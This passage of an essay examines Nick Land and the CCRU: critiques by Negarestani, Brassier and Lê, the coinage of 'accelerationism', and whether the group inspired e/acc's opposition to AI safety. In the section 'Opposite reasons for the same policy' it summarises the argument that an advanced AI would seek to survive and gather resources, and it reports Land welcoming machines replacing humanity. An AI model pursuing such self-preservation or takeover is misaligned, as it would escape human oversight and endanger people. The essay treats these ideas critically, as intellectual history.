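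The first half of this objection is not decisive, because a belief can have a mindless cause and still be true. Evolution is not directed at truth, yet it produced eyes that work fairly well. But Land would need to explain why some of our thoughts are more reliable than others, and he cannot do so while dismissing representation altogether. The second half is harder to answer. If human beings can speed capitalism up on purpose, they are agents with aims, which Land denies. If they can't, the advice to "accelerate the process" is empty, because there is nothing for an accelerationist to do.

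Brassier wanted to keep the attack on human-centred thought and drop the politics. In his book *Nihil Unbound* (2007), the extinction that matters is the one cosmologists expect, when the sun dies and, much later, matter disintegrates. Nobody has to cause or welcome it. Philosophers only have to accept that thought will perish and the world will go on without it, and that science, because it keeps correcting itself, is the best guide to that world. Brassier therefore holds that human values have no cosmic standing without wishing anybody dead, which is good evidence that the two views are separable. Lê, following Negarestani, objects that this leaves the science Brassier relies on under capitalism's control. Lê may be right, but that is a reason to add a politics to Brassier's view, which need not be Land's.

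Negarestani has since become Land's fiercest philosophical critic. He helped compile *Fanged Noumena*, and Land wrote an unpublished preface for Negarestani's book *Cyclonopedia*. In December 2025 he attacked Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the text for a talk that he promised was "not going to be polite". He argues that Land's position "immunizes itself against reasons" because Land treats objections as symptoms of human panic that need no answer. In Negarestani's account, Land replaces argument with selection, so that whatever wins in the market or in war proves itself by winning.

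Negarestani replies that winning proves only that something won. A price, for instance, records what people paid under particular conditions of scarcity and power, but does not show whether those conditions were right. He finds the same error in Land's later argument about Pythia, a superintelligent machine. Land reasoned that if we must go through Pythia to get anything we want, then Pythia must be what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he wants oxygen rather than writing.

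The charge of immunity to criticism fits Land's value judgements better than his predictions. In "Meltdown" he calls whatever resists the process the "Human Security System", which implies that anyone who objects is acting as a kind of police. But he also gave dates for his predictions, which anyone can check. Selection can sometimes be a reasonable guide to truth. A theory that survives many scientific tests has earned some trust because scientists designed those tests to expose errors, whereas markets reward what sells.

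Negarestani uses "the inhuman" to mean people's capacity to revise their idea of what a human being is in response to criticism from others. He does not defend humanism in the usual sense, since he rejects both worship of the present idea and the wish to be rid of it.

### Vincent Lê's defence

The most sympathetic reading of Land comes from Lê, who teaches philosophy in Melbourne. His 2018 article treats everything Land wrote, from the essays of the late 1980s to the blogs, as one sustained critique of human-centred philosophy. Kant had made the human mind the measure of what anyone can say about reality. Land looked for something that would overturn this standard, and began with death, which shows most plainly that reality does not stop where thought does. In the 1990s he found a more concrete candidate in capitalism and the artificial intelligence he expected it to build, which would be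 able to think what humans cannot. Hurst quotes Land's claim that "human brains are to thinking what medieval villages were to engineering".

Lê developed this interpretation in *Unknown Lands: Decoding Nick Land's Accelerationist Philosophy* (2025). Hurst calls it the first book-length appraisal of Land's ideas and says Lê wrote most of it in 2017 and 2018, before the recent wave of press profiles. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Lithuanian journal, also takes this approach and calls Land's philosophy "anti-anthropocentric".

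On Lê's reading, Land valued contact with reality above everything else, including survival, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks he believed in nothing or only wanted to shock. But Lê says outright that Land welcomed extinction, so he does not rebut that charge. In Lê's summary, a philosopher who really loves wisdom "must pursue our own death". The book's distributor also seems happy with the charge, since Manic's *Unknown Lands* advertises "perhaps the most apocalyptically nihilistic and yet powerfully ecstatic vision of the world".

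The reasoning also has a gap. If everyone were dead, only the machines could gain any knowledge. Lê says they would be free of human self-importance, and they might be. But Kant's problem arises for any mind that has its own way of taking things in, as a machine would. Even if a machine knew reality as it is, someone would still have to show that this knowledge was worth more than everyone alive.

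Lê is too generous about Land's later politics. He writes that Land claims only that progressives hold equality as a dogma, not that people are in fact unequal. He also writes that Land finds quarrels about race trivial beside the arrival of AI. But Hurst quotes Land's long 2012 text "The Dark Enlightenment", where he writes that to call the belief in substantial human equality a superstition "is to insult superstition". She also describes Land's current feed on X as full of crime statistics about race and immigration, which suggests that he does not find human differences trivial.

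### Plant, Fisher and the others

The charge fits the rest of the group much less well. Plant thought communities could end up "on the scrapheap of history" much as species die out. That is close to what Williamson objected to, but Plant called it painful for those communities. Reynolds found her "more humanely ambivalent" than Land. She told him she could not go along with the group's number mysticism, and that she disliked finding herself "in the role of the sensible, conservative one".

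Anna Greenspan's talk of merging with the molten metal at the centre of the Earth sounds alarming, but she described the underlying ideal, a state of free-flowing energy taken from Deleuze and Guattari, as "an ethical injunction", which implies a belief that some things have value. The CCRU's allies in Orphan Drift went further and ended their 1995 book with the words "human viewpoint redundant". Reynolds gathered that they expected humanity to leave the body behind and become pure spirit, which is closer to a religious hope than to a wish for extinction. Even Williamson found the group's search for "a kind of optimism" endearing.

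Fisher is the hardest case because he was close to Land's position and then left it. In the 1990s he mocked the idea that contradictions would bring capitalism down ("Nothing ever died of contradictions!"). But he also told Reynolds that capitalism contained a real struggle between forces that make everything the same and forces that spread out freely, and he sided with the latter.

By 2014 Fisher was describing the old position from outside. In *Practical Eliminativism*, he says that many of them had oriented themselves around "Landianism" in the 1990s, and traces it to an "impossible quest" to experience death. Lyddon, in *Notes Towards an Accelerationist Theology*, finds him drawing on Marx and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, and stressing eros, Freud's drive towards life, over thanatos, the drive towards death. But he had not become a conventional humanist. Lê reports that he still wanted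 to upset people's everyday picture of themselves, in practice as well as in theory, and proposed to do it through art.

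## Whether the group fathered the accelerationism that opposes AI safety

Some of the best-known technology investors now oppose nearly all restraints on AI, and journalists often trace their outlook through Land to Warwick. D'Ancona, for example, warns that the people building our future "are listening to Nick Land". The claim that the CCRU fathered this movement could mean that the two share a name, a vocabulary or an argument, or that particular people got their ideas from the group or from Land. One of these can be true without the others, since people can borrow a phrase while rejecting everything its inventor believed.

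### Where the name came from

Benjamin Noys, a critical theorist at the University of Chichester and an opponent of accelerationism, gave it its name. He remembers coming across Land and the CCRU in the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on Bataille, though the group did not form until 1995. He called their position "Deleuzian Thatcherism". In *Malign Velocities*, Noys (2014) explains that he chose the more precise word "accelerationism" when the ideas came back in the 2000s. He later found the word in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 science fiction novel by Roger Zelazny that he had read and forgotten.

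Accounts date the word "accelerationism" to either 2008 or 2010. It was already in use on 23 October 2008, when Fisher, a former member of the CCRU, began a blog post, k-punk's *Frankensteinian surgeon of the cities* (2008), by noting that "Ben" had written more about accelerationism. Ben is almost certainly Noys, who had his own blog. The later date refers to the word's appearance in Noys's book *The Persistence of the Negative*, which Eurozine's *Benjamin Noys*, a contributor's note, lists as forthcoming in September 2010. *Accelerated Times?*, an official account of Noys's research from his university, the University of Chichester, also gives 2010.

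In a passage that the blog Marginal Utility (2010) quoted that June, Noys applied the word "accelerationism" to French writers of the 1970s: Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. The *New Yorker*'s report that he coined it to describe Land's vision of capitalism is therefore too simple. Lê (2026), in the *Aeon* essay *The no-human future*, points out that Noys did not mention Land by name in 2010 and made the connection explicit only in 2014. Land has accepted the label. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he credits Noys with the name but finds the idea "already there, in its entirety" in Deleuze and Guattari's 1972 book.

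Left-wing writers then adopted the word approvingly, most prominently in the 2013 manifesto that Alex Williams wrote with Nick Srnicek. Several of the first accelerationist bloggers had been Land's students, according to Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a history of the word. But they wanted to speed up only what capitalism produces and cannot contain. Automation, for example, could make possible a world with much less work, which employers have reasons to prevent. When critics kept describing accelerationists as people who wanted to hasten a collapse, the blogger Pete Wolfendale protested that "this is not a position that anyone has ever held". He had a point about his friends, but the critics had not invented the idea, since Noys had originally summed up accelerationism as "the worse the better".

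Violent white nationalists do hold something like that position. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 recommended "destabilisation and accelerationism" in his manifesto. He hoped to make racial conflict so bad that society would break down and white people would take control of what was left. Terrorists had tried this long before they called it accelerationism, in cases that had nothing to do with Warwick or AI. Lê mentions the Order, an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s, and Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, compares the recent attacks to the "strategy of tension" in 1970s Italy, when the far right used violence to encourage authoritarian rule.

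Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in 2022, when two pseudonymous Twitter users, "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", coined the term. Its supporters want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The first half of the name is a joke about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The second half comes from a critic of Land. The name therefore links e/acc to Land only indirectly, and it doesn't show that either founder had read him.

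### "Techno-capital"

The shared vocabulary is better evidence of a link. Land's "Meltdown" begins with the Earth captured by a "technocapital singularity". In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, who runs one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In it he praises the "techno-capital machine", credits the term to Land, and names Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. According to the *New Yorker* profile that Kritik Bakış reposted, Andreessen has also called Land his "favorite philosopher".

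So Andreessen knows Land's work and took a phrase from it. But the list of saints shows less than people assume, because it has more than fifty names and nobody could agree with all of them. They include the free-market economists Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek and both founders of e/acc.

Andreessen also reversed the meaning of the phrase. He writes that the machine "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is", whereas in "Meltdown" people work for the machine until it no longer needs them. Lê therefore thinks technologists have misread Land as badly as the terrorists have. Andreessen may well have understood Land and disagreed, since someone can find a phrase useful without accepting the theory behind it.

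The evidence about the founders of e/acc is weaker. Noys says the movement borrows "ideas from Nick Land and from science fiction", but he doesn't say which ideas came from which. Land took a good deal from the same science fiction, above all from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, so e/acc may resemble his work partly because both drew on the same books. The *New Yorker* also quotes a joking post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "You cannot out-accelerate me", but this shows only that the word had become fashionable.

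"Technocapital" is also a doubtful inheritance from the CCRU as such. Land used it in "Meltdown" more than a year before the group formed.

Since 2022 e/acc has moved much closer to power. Figures aligned with it supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election, and once in office he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. In November 2025 Noys thought accelerationism was nearly dead as an intellectual movement, except for e/acc, which he placed in the "upper levels of the corporate world". In June 2026 Lê treated e/acc as one of the two kinds of accelerationism the public has heard of, along with the terrorists' kind.

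### Opposite reasons for the same policy

The texts of the 1990s do discuss attempts to restrain machine intelligence. The police in "Meltdown" come from *Neuromancer*, in which a special force stops artificial intelligences from making themselves more intelligent. Land thought such a force would lose. He wrote that machines might take "a few decades" to surpass us, but that it was "utterly superstitious" to expect human rule to last for centuries. His phrase "Human Security System" covers much more than the control of AI, including the state and the ordinary sense of being a self.

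In "Meltdown" Land did not consider the central question in AI safety, which is whether engineers could build a powerful machine that reliably does what people want. The question cannot arise in his story because the machine is already using us.

By the 2010s, Land and other neoreactionary bloggers were using "the Cathedral" to mean the universities, media and officials who, in their view, enforce progressive opinion. In 2013, Compact reports, Land wrote that whatever it would take to prevent a technological singularity, "the Cathedral is what it will be". This is recognisably his old argument about the Human Security System, except that he now blamed progressives for holding technology back.

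The table compares "Meltdown" with Land's later writings and with e/acc, as Andreessen and the movement's critics describe it. The first column gives Land's version of the group's ideas. Plant's version would differ, because she wanted street markets to beat corporations.

| | "Meltdown", as the CCRU printed it | Land since about 2010 | e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Nothing human survives | Mankind is capital's "temporary host, not its master" | Technology makes human lives better |
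| Markets | A runaway process that learns to make intelligence | The same process, which grows only in order to grow | The best way to solve any problem |
| The state | Tries to regain control and falls apart | Democracy should give way to authoritarian city-states | Should not hold technology back |
| Control of AI | The police try it and fail | People can cooperate with the process but not command it | Political and moral checks should go |

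People group the three together because they all oppose restraints on AI, as the last row shows. But their reasons conflict. Land has adopted an argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which d'Ancona describes. It holds that an advanced AI will probably try to survive, gather resources and become more intelligent, because doing so would help it achieve any goal. AI safety researchers use the same argument to explain why such a machine could be dangerous. Land agrees with them about the danger and differs only in welcoming the result. Andreessen has to deny the danger, or at least play it down, because he argues for speed on the grounds that it benefits people. He even argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths.

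If Andreessen came to believe that Land was right about the future, he would lose his main reason for hurrying. He also doesn't need Land's ideas to oppose regulating AI. Anyone who believes that competition solves problems and that regulators mostly get in the way will oppose most AI regulation, and economists on Andreessen's list were making the general case against regulation long before AI existed.

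Some supporters of e/acc may be closer to Land than Andreessen is. Noys describes the movement's aim as spreading human consciousness through the universe, "or whatever replaces that consciousness". Anyone content with the replacement has accepted a good part of "Meltdown", but would still differ from Land over what to do. Land's advice to his readers in 2013, which Xenogothic quotes, was "Do nothing". He told Sobchak in 2025 that the only agency left to us is "alignment", meaning listening to the process and cooperating with it. This reverses the word's meaning in AI safety, where it refers to making machines serve human purposes. Supporters of e/acc, by contrast, give money to candidates and campaign against rules, which makes sense only if they think politics can still change the outcome.

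### An evening in San Francisco

The *New Yorker* published an account of Land's visit to San Francisco in February 2026. About a hundred people came to a mansion to hear him at his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. David Holz, the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted the event, and Richard Craib, whose hedge fund lets AI choose its trades, paid to fly Land in. Many in the group that later followed Land out to a fire pit mentioned working for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney.

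People in the crowd asked Land what the point of politics was if humanity was doomed, and what the point of having children was. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct the machines towards human ends, and said she felt "an incredible urge to make it stop". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". The reporter found the crowd starstruck but not particularly right-wing, and was surprised by how unsure they seemed about the world they were building.

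The event is good evidence that people in the industry are curious about Land and no longer embarrassed to be seen with him. Tivy, who organised it, said that five years earlier he would have thrown a *New Yorker* reporter out. But the event does little to show that Land has changed what the companies do. The article does not give the number of employees who came from each company or their jobs, and people who go to hear someone predict doom may be looking for reasons to doubt him. Grimes's question was close to the one that AI safety researchers ask.

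The order of events also counts against a strong influence. The guests came because AI had begun to resemble Land's predictions, and they wanted to know what he thought would happen next. Their interest in him looks more like a result of the AI boom than a cause of it. Showing that Land influenced the boom would require something like an engineer or an executive who changed course after reading him and said so. Andreessen comes closest, but he adopted the phrase without the philosophy. D'Ancona remarks that every self-respecting "tech bro" owns a well-thumbed copy of *Fanged Noumena*, but he does not say how he knows.

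Land told Compact in October 2025 that he had "no idea" how much influence he had in the technology industry, and that he was not in regular contact with anyone there. This is useful testimony, though the San Francisco visit soon made the second part out of date. He also said that the influence ran "completely the other way", but this doesn't help establish who influenced whom, because it restates an idea from his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", that the history of capitalism is an invasion by an artificial intelligence from the future.

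In a more ordinary sense, the influence ran the other way, because Silicon Valley already had its own advocates of decentralised technology and Land was reading them. In 1994 Land said in a BBC documentary, *Visions of Heaven and Hell*, that companies, societies and computers were all moving from central command towards webs that change from the bottom up. Compact notes that better-known guests from the Californian technology world said much the same in the programme. At about that time Land also reviewed *Out of Control*, a book about self-organising systems by Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine, who is also on Andreessen's list of saints.

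### Neoreaction and the rest of the group

Those who see a continuous line from the CCRU to today's technology right usually trace it through neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement that Land joined and named in the early 2010s. Much of neoreaction's political programme came from Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug and wanted states to be run like companies. Land's long essay "The Dark Enlightenment" is largely about Yarvin's writings. The two men did not meet until the evening in San Francisco, where, according to the *New Yorker*, they seemed to have little to say to each other.

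e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries* credits Land with a philosophical depth that the others could not supply, and much of it came from his work in the 1990s. Compact makes the best case for continuity, arguing that in both decades Land wanted to free capitalism from whatever was holding it back, and that he mainly changed his mind about what that was. In the 1990s he expected the internet to dissolve individuals into anonymous swarms. Then Facebook, part of an industry whose politics he hated, gave everyone a profile under their real name, and he turned against the progressives he blamed. This account of Land is convincing, but it explains his move to the right by events after the CCRU had ended, so it does not show that the group's ideas alone led there.

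Land was the only prominent member of the CCRU to arrive at neoreaction, which counts against the idea that the group's thinking leads there naturally. Fisher spent his last years looking for a way to turn technology against capitalism. Iain Hamilton Grant, from Land's old circle, told the Guardian in 2017 that he tried not to read Land's newer work, and that people in the accelerationist movement thought Land was "sounding like a thug".

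Haworth has done the most detailed research on the line from the 1980s zines through the CCRU to neoreaction, in which he traces a way of using media. The group's website had a page of about seventy links, including ones to an Aleister Crowley library and material on alien abduction, and 53 keywords hidden in its code. He suggests that the keywords were meant to attract search engines, so that someone looking for a style of dance music might end up reading about demons. Haworth compares this with the neoreactionary idea of "taking the red pill", since both promise hidden knowledge to anyone willing to go deep enough. The comparison is about style and recruitment, and has no bearing on whether anyone should regulate AI.

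Haworth calls it "poor historicism" to suggest that Land and the CCRU gave rise to the far-right subcultures of the past decade, and he names Noys among those who have suggested it. In his view, Land's later fame led people to look back at the CCRU and find what seemed to be causes of those subcultures. One of his examples is a joke diagram from 2020 of the secret powers that run the world. It includes the "CCRU Remnant Enclave (Shanghai)", though the last event on the group's own list took place nearly twenty years earlier.
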